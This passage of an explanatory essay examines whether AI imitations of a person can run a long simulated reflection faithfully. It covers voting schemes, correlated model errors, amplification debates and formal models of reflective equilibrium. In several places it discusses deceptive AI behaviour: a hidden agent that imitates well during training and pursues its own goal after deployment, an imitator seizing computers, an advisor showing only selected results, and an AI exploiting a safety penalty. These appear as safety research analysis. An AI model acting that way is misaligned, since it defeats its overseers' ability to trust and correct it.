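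Training made some of these errors harder to fix, because each model learned to combine summaries written by earlier models but in use had to combine its own, which were different. More training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up. Models have become far more capable since 2021 and can now read a whole novel at once, but simulating a century of reflection would still require some way to decide what to pass from one stage to the next.

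### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting successfully on a much longer task. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call to a language model handled one move. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

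For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

*1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)*

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists gpt-4.1-mini as the cheapest suitable commercial model in its tests. The model was wrong on 0.22% of moves. Without voting, it would make its first mistake after about 450 moves on average and about 2,300 mistakes in the whole puzzle. The formula gives less than a 1% chance of a perfect solution with a required lead of *k* = 2 votes and about a 99% chance with *k* = 3, because each extra vote of lead makes a wrong choice about 450 times less likely. The projected cost was $3,500. A cheaper model, gpt-4.1-nano, was wrong on 36% of moves, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes and cost about $42,000.

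The full run with *k* = 3 made no mistakes. The required lead in votes grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, provided that the system votes on every step. If each call handles several steps, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because whole sequences of moves rarely match.

Meyerson and colleagues still had trouble with shared errors. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The system reduced this by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper shows, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and so moved the wrong disk. If most copies had made that mistake, the wrong move would have won the vote.

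The task also suited voting unusually well because the prompt contained the whole strategy, every move had one correct answer, and the system could check whether two answers matched. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the project, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves creative reasoning for later work. In a small further experiment, agents also voted on how to divide a problem. That version got all the five-digit multiplications right and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication problems also have only one correct answer.

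*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER to an error-correcting code in which errors shrink to almost nothing as they pass through the network. The same mathematics doesn't apply to debate between models, because their messages can be persuasive but wrong. Christiano's three agents talk before they vote, so their setup is closer to debate than to MAKER.

### How often models make the same mistakes

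Language models share many of their errors on factual questions and judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted.

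Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. They estimated a correlation ρ between the models' underlying tendencies to err, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that equally accurate models fail on exactly the same cases. For repeated samples from one model, the median ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84, and taking the majority of three such samples brought almost no improvement. For models from different families, ρ was about 0.6.

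Even an infinitely large committee has a minimum error rate when ρ is above 0. Suppose the difficulty of each question affects all the models alike, and their remaining errors are independent. In a very large committee the independent errors cancel, but the majority is still wrong on every question that is hard enough to mislead more than half the models. If each model is right with probability *p*, the remaining error rate is

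*Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)*

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same kind of limit. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, a single model is wrong 20% of the time and an infinite committee 14% of the time. If the same correlation held for models that were right 99% of the time, the committee would be wrong on 0.13% of decisions. A team that combined ten of its decisions would fail 1.3% of the time, which is more often than a single model fails on one decision.

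Panels of different models do much better on some kinds of question. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The most common answer was correct for 36.7% of the problems, and the answer chosen by having a model score the solutions was correct for 30%. The answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers was correct for 56.7%, which was every problem with a correct solution among the 12. Wrong answers to these problems are scattered, so several models seldom agree on one. The whole panel never agreed on the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but it did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad knowledge test with up to ten options.

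Discussion doesn't reliably improve on a vote. In *SLMJury* (2026), where small models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, and no debate did as well as its strongest member alone. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which also used fairly small models, concludes that more samples can't remove a model's bias on a particular numerical question, but combining models whose biases point in different directions can.

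These results seem to conflict with MAKER, where votes from a single model were enough. In a preliminary test of 10,000 Hanoi moves, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini shared no errors, whereas they would have shared about 22 if their errors were perfectly correlated. The most likely explanation is that the Hanoi mistakes were mostly lapses in following a rule the model knew. A second attempt usually avoids such a lapse but doesn't remove a false belief.

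### Voting on a person's reflections

Many errors in a simulated reflection would probably be more like false beliefs than lapses. If a person's records make them look more trusting than they are, every copy will be too trusting. Training several companies' models on the records might remove some biases that come from a particular model, but it wouldn't remove those that come from gaps in the records.

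These studies all measured the remaining shared error using questions with known answers, so nobody could measure it that way in a simulated reflection. *SLMJury* notes a similar problem with choosing judges whose errors differ, which requires knowing where each judge fails. The person could check answers only early in the reflection.

Voting can also remove the person's own indecision, as choosing the most probable answer does in distillation. If three perfect copies of Mara vote on the estate, the division she would choose with probability 0.7 wins 78% of the time, and with a hundred copies it wins almost always. This hardly matters when she would endorse either division, but voting over many steps could eliminate every path that begins with a less likely thought.

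Some parts of a reflective step have answers that copies can check. They could vote on whether a summary leaves out a premise, whether an argument's conclusion follows, or whether the person's notes already contain an objection to it. MAKER's results suggest that voting could make this kind of work very reliable, at least where the model's errors are lapses. Copies can't check in the same way whether the argument should change the person's mind, and three copies that agree about it may just share a bias.

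## Whether an inexact copy of a person can be trusted

Some difference between the model and the person will remain however many copies vote, and its effect depends on the kind of difference. A copy that thinks a little too slowly may just take longer to reach the person's own values, but one that is slightly too easy to persuade may reach someone else's. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which Yudkowsky published with Christiano's replies inserted.

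### Three ways to be inexact

Yudkowsky granted the main argument for imitation, which is that an exact copy of a decent person is as decent as that person. Nobody can assume the same of an AI trained to win a person's approval. For example, he imagined training an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that a program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A program written by an exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would contain only what that programmer would have put in it.

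Yudkowsky then asked how fast this guarantee weakens as the copy becomes less exact, and found that it depends on what "less exact" means.

Yudkowsky expected that even if the copy's outputs were numerically close to the person's, this would give very little protection against a clever adversary, who can choose the small change that does the most harm. For example, removing one "not" from a thousand-word letter can reverse its advice. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that even without an adversary, a small numerical error in training can become exponentially larger in use.

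The copy might instead behave exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. Yudkowsky thought this would be a fairly good guarantee, because a slightly duller Christiano still wouldn't hide phone signals in a puzzle solver. But to rely on this, someone would have to know that the copy differed in no other way, and no training method provides that knowledge.

Or the copy might be good enough that a human judge can't tell it from a human, but Yudkowsky saw no guarantee then against anything a human can't detect. In a long reflection, such a fault could be quite ordinary. A judge who talked to a simulated person for a day would have no chance of noticing a bias of 0.00001 per step, but in the earlier example that bias added up to 0.1 over 10,000 steps.

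More testing helps only slowly if the faults are rare. Yudkowsky considered a model that predicts a person's messages honestly, except that it assigns one millionth of the probability to harmful messages of its own. It gives each message the real person writes 0.999999 times the probability that an honest model would. After *N* messages, the evidence against the dishonest model is about e^(*N*/1,000,000) to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about 6.9 million messages, and in Yudkowsky's version each of these samples required a person to think for a day. He doubled the figure to allow for dishonest models that do well by chance. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad model.

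### Copies of copies

Yudkowsky used *D* for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows. A *D-imitation* is a copy of a person with that much imperfection, and a *DD-imitation* is an equally imperfect copy of a team of D-imitations. Before taking an interest in Christiano's scheme, he wanted to be convinced that both kinds of copy reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate. He also wanted evidence that teams of copies could do important work while staying aligned as a whole, and that someone could train such copies safely.

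A good D-imitation doesn't guarantee a good DD-imitation. Suppose a copy is slightly more deferential than the original person. On its own, it would probably do no harm. But in a team where every copy relies on the others' summaries, a false claim may go unchallenged, and the next model then learns to imitate a team that never objects.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Beating Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, is easier than imitating his play so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. An AI that could copy a human exactly would therefore have to be more capable than a human, and its makers would need a way to trust it before they could use it to make trustworthy copies.

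Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his approach didn't depend on it. He expected the copies to "mess up all over the place", and wanted to ensure that being much less competent would not make them misaligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, such as a process inside the model that searches for ways to achieve something harmful. He hoped to prevent this by having a more capable overseer, with access to the model's internal computation, look for actions chosen for a hidden purpose. He also hoped to use other methods to find situations in which the model was especially likely to behave badly. He considered both tasks hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

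This reply works better for an assistant than for a simulated reflection. If an assistant misreads a request, the user can repeat it, but a lapse of competence in a reflection can change the values it produces. A simulated Mara who can't follow a difficult argument against her current view of fairness will keep that view, whereas the real Mara would have given it up. The simulation has no hidden purpose, so an overseer looking for one would find nothing wrong.

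### Bob's million years

The dispute resumed three years later in the comments on a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2021), *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. "Prosaic" alignment relies on current machine-learning methods. Hubinger wanted to train *myopic* agents, whose objective covers their next action but not its consequences. One example is a model whose only objective is to do what HCH, the imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would do.

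A commenter, Edouard Harris, restated the idea using the example of a trustworthy man named Bob. If engineers could copy Bob's brain into a computer and run it a million times faster, they could give him a million subjective years to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI. Since they can't copy his brain, they might train a model on his behaviour and give the model the million years instead.

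Yudkowsky answered that nobody would have an accurate enough copy of Bob until long after some other AI had ended the world. He argued that any copies available before then would be flawed, and that giving them enormous amounts of work would be fatal. Harris asked whether he meant that copying errors, even random ones that no adversary had chosen, were a bigger danger than Bob's own character. "Closer, yeah," Yudkowsky replied. He added that complicated enough arrangements would eventually break even a perfect copy of Bob, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that.

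He didn't explain how random errors would do so much damage, but the length of the task makes it plausible. A million years is about 365 million day-long steps. If each step has an independent chance of an irreparable failure, that chance must be below about one in 3.5 billion for the simulation to have a 90% chance of avoiding any such failure. The limit would be far less strict if later reflection could repair most failures.

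Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob isn't safe to amplify, and may not be safe even to train, because it could have acquired a different goal that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour. He wanted a model that tries to imitate an amplified Bob. This could be dangerous too, because an agent whose goal is to imitate as accurately as possible might seize more computers to do it. His solution was to define the model's goal in terms of the action it outputs rather than the state of the world, so that it gains nothing by changing the world first.

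Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong goal. He said the other steps of his plan, including ways to check what kind of agent the training had produced, were meant to prevent this.

If all of this worked, it would remove errors that come from a model with aims of its own, but a model that did aim to imitate Bob would still make errors because its data about him is limited. These are the random errors Harris asked about, and the bounds on drift apply to them whatever the model's aims.

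### Safety from extinction and faithful values

Imitation seems to protect against some disasters. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator should be good at imitation, so it would probably not do this.

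Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. Most involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole. One argument is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and the part of the model that decides this might take over the world to make the predictions more accurate. They reply that this part has only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of its own effects stops at the end of that computation, so it has no reason to plan beyond it.

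In another argument, a hidden agent imitates well during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own goal once people use the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this agent's only useful job would be the trivial one of approving the output of whichever part of the network works out what a human would do. Training adjusts the whole network to improve its predictions, so it would tend to put the agent's share of the network to better use. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

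A reader objected to their starting point because no human has ever had the chance to dominate everyone else, so there are no data on whether people would take it, and some might well do so. The same objection applies to long reflection, since there are no data on what anyone would think after a thousand years of it.

Even if Cohen and Hutter are right that a good imitator would almost never cause extinction, it might not keep the values of the person it imitates. Their argument relies on extinction being very unlike anything people cause, but a model's values can change while its behaviour remains human-like. In the earlier example, Ana gave the welfare of future generations a weight of 3 out of 10, and Ben gave it 8. A model of Ana that drifted from 3 to 8 would still pass a test for human-like behaviour, although it would no longer share her view. The argument does give some reason to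 expect a good imitator's errors to stay within the range of human views, at least in situations similar to its data.

Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators probably won't cause extinction, but they consider AI agents that plan over the long term dangerous. In proposals such as Christiano's from 2012, such an agent would act on the simulated person's verdict. Even if the imitator is harmless while it thinks, its conclusions may not be a safe goal for a much more powerful planner.

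### An advisor slightly smarter than the person

A 2025 proposal by Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski, *adversarially robust augmentation and distillation*, relies on imitation being safe. A person, the "principal", works with an AI advisor only slightly smarter than they are. Strict rules determine which advice the principal may use, and they should guarantee that following it doesn't harm the principal on average. A new model then learns to imitate the pair, becomes the next principal, and gets a slightly smarter advisor of its own. The extra ability comes from the advisor, not from combining copies as in Christiano's scheme.

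Wyeth and Demski use a bet to show what the rules must handle. The principal can take $6 or gamble on ten puzzles. Chance picks one puzzle, and the gamble pays $10 if that puzzle's solution has a certain property, which the principal would expect of about half the solutions. The principal can't solve the puzzles but can check a solution. Suppose the advisor supplies solutions to five of them, and all five would pay. If the other five are ordinary puzzles, the gamble is worth

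*0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × $10 = $7.50*

But the advisor may have solved all ten puzzles and shown only the winners. In that case the gamble is worth $5, so a careful principal takes the $6. If the principal knows that the other five puzzles are too hard for the advisor, the advisor can't have left them out because they were losers, and the gamble is worth $7.50.

Wyeth estimated a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone did everything right, partly because inaccurate copying or the isolation of the simulation might drive the copied principal insane. He later doubted that the plan was workable, because it needs limits on what the advisor can compute, and a large language model may have done an enormous amount of relevant computation during training and stored the results. In the example, the principal could then never be sure that a puzzle was too hard for the advisor. Wyeth still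 thought the proposal simplified the alignment problem in a way that could help theoretical work.

The proposal started from the idea that people can become better thinkers without changing their values. One commenter disagreed because their own values had changed greatly after they stopped believing state propaganda. Idealized reflection is supposed to allow such changes. Rules that protect the principal from harm, as defined by the principal's present values, might have blocked the advice that led to the commenter's change.

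### A snapshot of a person

In the comments on that proposal, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation may capture a person as they are now but not how they learn over weeks and months. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* uses the term *continual learning* for the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence, and notes that most current AI systems don't have it by default. For example, a language model ordinarily retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

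Byrnes developed the objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He thinks a language model can imitate "Joe today" well, and can also imitate Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training data cover that subject. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe changes during the month, at least not well enough to show how years of work on an entirely new subject would change him.

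Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and adjusting its *weights*, the numbers inside a network that determine its behaviour. Suppose another model trains on a complete record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to a rating of 2,500, which is grandmaster level. Its weights are then frozen, and it has to continue the record up to 3,500. Byrnes is confident that it would fail, because it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what AlphaZero achieves by changing its weights over millions of games. He thinks the only practical way to find out where such a learning process leads is to run it.

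Commenters replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them later, and that training could make it better at this. Byrnes answered that notes about an advanced idea are useless to a reader who doesn't know the basic ones, and that a model with frozen weights is in that position every time it reads its own notes. He predicted that a model trained without any linear algebra couldn't advance the subject if it had only textbooks to read, but nobody had tested this. Another commenter pointed out that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have seemed to rule out imitating an expert for eight hours. Byrnes thinks tasks of that length require hardly any new learning from a model that has read billions of lines of code.

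Byrnes expects someone to build an AI that really does keep learning, but he argues that such a system would no longer be purely an imitator. For example, a Pac-Man player could start by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, but if it then keeps learning in order to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Wyeth answered that a good enough imitator would learn as the person learns, with no separate objective. Byrnes accepted that this was possible in principle, if the designers could search a family of learning methods that included the person's own. Wyeth agreed that imitating someone for a thousand years might be hard, and that the right answer isn't even clear, because nobody has lived that long.

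This objection is especially serious for simulated reflection, because reflection is itself a kind of learning. Even a snapshot that was perfect when it was made takes every step as the person would have taken it on the first day. Suppose each day of reflection changes how the person thinks, so that their true step moves a further 0.00001 away from the snapshot's. The error on day *t* is then 0.00001 × *t*, which stays below 0.0001 for the first week, and few tests would detect it. But if *L* is 1 and the errors all point the same way, the drift grows with the square of the time. It reaches 0.05 after 100 days and 5 after 1,000 days, which is half of a ten-point scale.

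A snapshot may also stop changing too early. Once it has worked through everything its present concepts allow, its answers will settle, and an observer could mistake this for reflective equilibrium, even though the real person might have gone on to learn a concept that reopened the question.

Christiano's scheme tries to avoid long periods of learning by dividing the work among many copies that each work for only a day. In 2018, Yudkowsky doubted that this could replace the learning. He imagined people who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day, and asked how any number of them, working one after another, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He argued that if they succeeded by following instructions none of them understood, their good character would have no influence on what the system did. Christiano expected that people who think only briefly would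 eventually reach good enough answers, and hoped that experiments would settle the disagreement.

### When a search selects the errors

The puzzle bet shows why it matters how an error reaches the simulated person. The five unsolved puzzles are worth their average value if they were left out by chance, but may be worth nothing if an adversary chose which to leave out. The earlier ranked-arguments example showed the same thing for rare, extreme mistakes, but a search can also make ordinary small errors a problem.

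Suppose arguments differ in how persuasive the real person would find them, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's ratings add independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average error for a randomly chosen argument is zero. Suppose the simulated person has a computer rate 1,000 arguments each day and reads only the one with the highest rating. On average, that argument's rating is about 3.6 above the mean, and about 0.7 of that is error. The real person would still find the argument unusually persuasive, but less so than the copy does.

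The winning argument is nearly always overrated. The search has therefore turned random errors into a bias, which can grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square root. More searching increases the bias, and the winner's average error rises to about 1.1 with a million arguments.

The search can happen without anyone running it deliberately. Christiano's list of harmful pressures that could arise in a large team of copies includes "memetic" selection, in which some patterns of thought spread because people tend to repeat them. If two slogans start out equally common, but copies pass on one an average of 1.1 times per round and the other only once, the first will be about 117 times as common as the second after 50 rounds. If the real person would have found both equally worth repeating, a small error in the model will have determined which idea dominates the reflection.

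Imitation has an advantage here over training methods that reward a model for satisfying a judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, gives imitation a low rating for the incentive to exploit errors in the systems that help train a model, and gives high ratings to AI debate and to models trained to please a learned judge. Imitation loses some of this advantage if the simulated person uses a powerful search to find arguments, because the search then optimizes against an imperfect model of the person.

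Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that staying close to the imitation isn't a reliable defence. They study a common safeguard that lets an AI pursue a reward but penalizes it for moving far from a model of trusted behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the AI is certain to take an action that the model gives probability *p*, the penalty is log(1/*p*). For an action that a trusted person would take with probability 10^−15, the penalty should be 34.5. But if the model, unsure in an unfamiliar situation, gives the action a probability of one in a million, the penalty is only 13.8. An AI with a penalty limit of 20 could then take the action, which the limit would have ruled out if the model had been accurate.

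Cohen and colleagues instead recommend the imitator described earlier, which asks for help when plausible models of the person make different predictions. However, it currently needs too much computation to use without approximations.

Researchers could measure this kind of error directly in short reflections by showing the living person the arguments that the model ranks highest. A random sample could miss the error, because a model might do very well on random arguments and badly on the ones it ranks highest. If the person consistently finds these weaker than the model predicted, the gap shows how much the search favors arguments that the model overrates. The test works only for arguments the person can already understand, and a long search would probably turn up many that they can't.

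## Whether reflection corrects its own mistakes

People often notice their own mistakes and undo them, and a simulated person may do the same. Whether they do can matter more than how accurate each step is. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious mistake, and each later step has a 1 in 10 chance of removing it. However long the simulation runs, the chance that it ends with such a mistake is about 1%. But if one in every thousand of these mistakes is permanent, a permanent mistake occurs about once in a million steps. A simulation of 10,000 steps then has about a 1% chance of making at least one, but a simulation of Bob's million years is practically certain to make one.

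### Three kinds of mistake

A *false factual belief* can conflict with evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay on the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. A simulated person can discover such a mistake only with access to real evidence. If a simulated Mara underestimates what her son's treatment costs, she can correct herself by looking up the price. But if the model also generates the price list, the list may contain the same error.

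A person can discover an *inconsistency* by thought alone. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, thinks that nobody may let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that people may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs, but he can't work out by logic alone which to give up. If an error in the simulation caused the conflict, the simulated Giovanni may keep the error and discard a belief that the real Giovanni would have kept.

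A *shifted basic value* may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who reads it will afterwards regard egoism as an insight. Small modelling errors could have a similar effect on Mara by slowly reducing the weight she gives to need compared with equality. A sudden shift might clash with her other judgments and show up as an inconsistency, but in a slow shift those judgments have time to adjust. Her old notes would show that she had changed, but not whether the change was a mistake, since idealized reflection is supposed to change people.

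### The basin of attraction

Christiano expected that people who deliberate would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each thought only briefly. He gave a more specific reason for optimism in *Corrigibility* (2017), which discusses AI systems that leave their overseers in control and accept correction.

An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so if it started with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, it would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Agents that start with different errors should therefore move toward the same acceptable outcome, and Christiano says they lie in a "basin of attraction".

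Christiano thinks it should be fairly easy to get an agent into the basin of corrigibility, because even without an accurate model of people's preferences, it can predict that they don't want an AI to lie to them or ignore the off button. He also expects the basin to protect repeated amplification. The values of a team of copies may drift, but he expects the team to keep trying to correct the drift unless it becomes large enough to destroy their corrigibility. He acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that an AI might learn corrigibility unreliably.

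This argument treats a wrong value as a wrong belief about what another person wants, which the agent can check by asking that person. If a simulated Mara's concern for need has faded, she isn't mistaken about anyone else's preferences, and if she asks herself what she wants, her answer will reflect the faded concern. She would be closer to Christiano's agent if she knew she was a simulation and tried to work out what the real Mara would conclude. She might then treat a sudden change of heart as possible evidence of a fault. But after thirty simulated years, she couldn't check her conclusions with the real Mara, who wouldn't have done those thirty years of reflection.

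Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about how engineers improve their designs by testing a system, understanding what went wrong and fixing it. On this reading, people outside the system make the corrections, and they must be able to recognize a fault. They could recognize many faults in a week of simulated reflection, but they couldn't recognize faults in conclusions they can't understand.

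Wei Dai objected in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that the overseer's own values may be distorted. The overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against it, or choose advisors who agree with it. A corrigible AI would help such a person get what they currently want. A good outcome would also require a basin of attraction around the values the person should have reached. Such a basin would also help an AI that tries to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would have a smaller advantage than Christiano supposed.

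One commenter guessed that such a basin exists for a sufficiently careful process, though it may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. A system that tried to work out values much as people do would look for mistakes in its reasoning, using its current idea of what a mistake is. It is harder to be wrong about broad principles of good thinking than about particular values, so the system might remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. This is plausible for false beliefs and inconsistencies, because good thinking includes checking for both, but less so for a shifted basic value, which can survive any number of these checks.

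### Stable but wrong

Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains how reflection can settle on a bad result. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when they no longer want to change their morality or their rules for revising it. They therefore judge whether the reflection is complete only by the morality they end up with, and a terrible morality passes this test as well as a good one if it meets its own standards.

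Errors make a bad ending more likely, because a process that reaches a stable state by accident stays there. Armstrong gives the example of someone who values both individual freedom and the preservation of human cultures. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping either would make it much easier to be consistent. A dropped value is unlikely to come back. Repairing an inconsistency can therefore shift a basic value and leave no inconsistency to reveal the change.

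Suppose a person has ten basic values, and at each step the simulation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing each one. If lost values never return, fewer than four remain on average after 10,000 steps. If each lost value has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning at each step, about nine are present on average in the long run. A simulation could make lost values more likely to return by recording every value the person gives up and asking them to reconsider it later, preferably before the rest of their views have adjusted to the loss.

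One reader proposed forbidding people to resolve an inconsistency in a way that makes their morality simpler, and Armstrong had suggested something similar. But another reader pointed out that replacing separate moral rules for people of different races with a single rule for everyone also simplifies a person's morality, so the ban would block that improvement too.

Another commenter doubted that reflection has an endpoint. Human values have changed along with societies and may never stop changing. If so, it would make more sense to ask what a good process of change looks like than where it ends. An AI that waited for a final verdict would wait forever. If it instead acted on the views reached in year 1,000 of reflection, it would need a reason to prefer them to the views of year 900.

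### A computer model of reflective equilibrium

*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person starts with judgments on some topic and looks for a theory, or a few principles, that would systematize them. The judgments are the views the person actually holds (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*), and the principles are a proposed description of that outlook.

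Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a program. In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences with known logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept or reject, and they may leave others open. Their *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The program gives each combination of commitments and theory a score,

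*Z = aA + sS + fF*

*A* (account) measures how closely the implications of the theory match the commitments. *S* (systematicity) is high when a few principles imply a great deal. *F* (faithfulness) measures how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The program chooses the theory with the highest score for the current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

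One of their examples has seven sentences: P and Q, which can serve as principles, and *a* to *e*. P implies *a*, *b*, *c* and not *d*. Q implies *c*, *d*, *e* and not *b*. Someone who starts with *a*, *b* and *c* ends up with P as their whole theory. Someone who starts with *a*, *b*, *c* and Q has inconsistent views, because Q rules out *b*. They give up Q and reach the same endpoint. If the first is a real person and the second is a faulty copy, reflection removes the copy's error completely.

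Reflection doesn't always correct its own mistakes. A person who starts with *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* and not *d* also ends up with P. If the copy wrongly starts with *d* instead of not *d*, P and Q systematize its views equally well, and the program chooses between them at random. If it chooses Q, the copy and the person contradict each other on four of the seven sentences. Both are fully consistent, and each has a simple theory that explains everything they believe, so the copy has no reason to reconsider.

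Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random sets of commitments on this topic. In 95% of cases, it stopped at a state with the highest possible score. In the other 5%, it stopped at a lower-scoring state because changing only the theory or only the commitments brought no improvement. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model. The versions that consider changing only one sentence at a time, as a person might, found a highest-scoring state less often when the topic contained more sentences.

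The faithfulness score partly addresses Armstrong's concern because it depends on the starting point as well as the endpoint. It can protect a simulated person's values if the recorded initial commitments are the real person's. But if the simulation starts each day from a summary of the previous day and treats that summary as the initial view, the score will favor keeping the previous day's errors. It also favors keeping any mistakes the real person started with.

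### Different starts and different endpoints

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the model to measure how often different starting commitments lead to the same result. He generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight random arguments connecting them, and ran the model on each topic from two random sets of commitments. He counted only complete equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

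Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one complete equilibrium. About 77% of these led to exactly one. The other 23% could lead to more than one, because the program sometimes chose at random between equally good revisions. For 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one equilibrium, but both led to the same one for only 648 topics, or about 27%.

Even when the endpoints differed, they were compatible more often than the starting points. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Compatibility rose from 7% of the starting pairs to 31% of the final pairs. Of the pairs that began incompatible, 27% became compatible, while 17% of the pairs that began compatible became incompatible. This second change is a risk for simulated reflection, because a copy that starts with views compatible with the person's can still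 come to contradict them.

In another experiment, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting commitments, 2,186 in all, on each of 30 topics. For a typical topic, 870 of these sets led to a complete equilibrium, but only about 22 of the equilibria were different. Reflection therefore ruled out most combinations of views, but it didn't rule out any single view, since every sentence in every topic was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other.

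The results depended on the weights:

| account | systematicity | faithfulness | pairs with the same endpoint | typical number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 16 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 22 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 55 |

When faithfulness has more weight, fewer pairs reach the same endpoint. As with contraction, a process that keeps more of the differences between people also keeps more of those between a person and a faulty copy. The weights are also part of how someone reflects. If a model gives simplicity slightly more weight than the person does, the steps can all look reasonable and still lead to a different theory.

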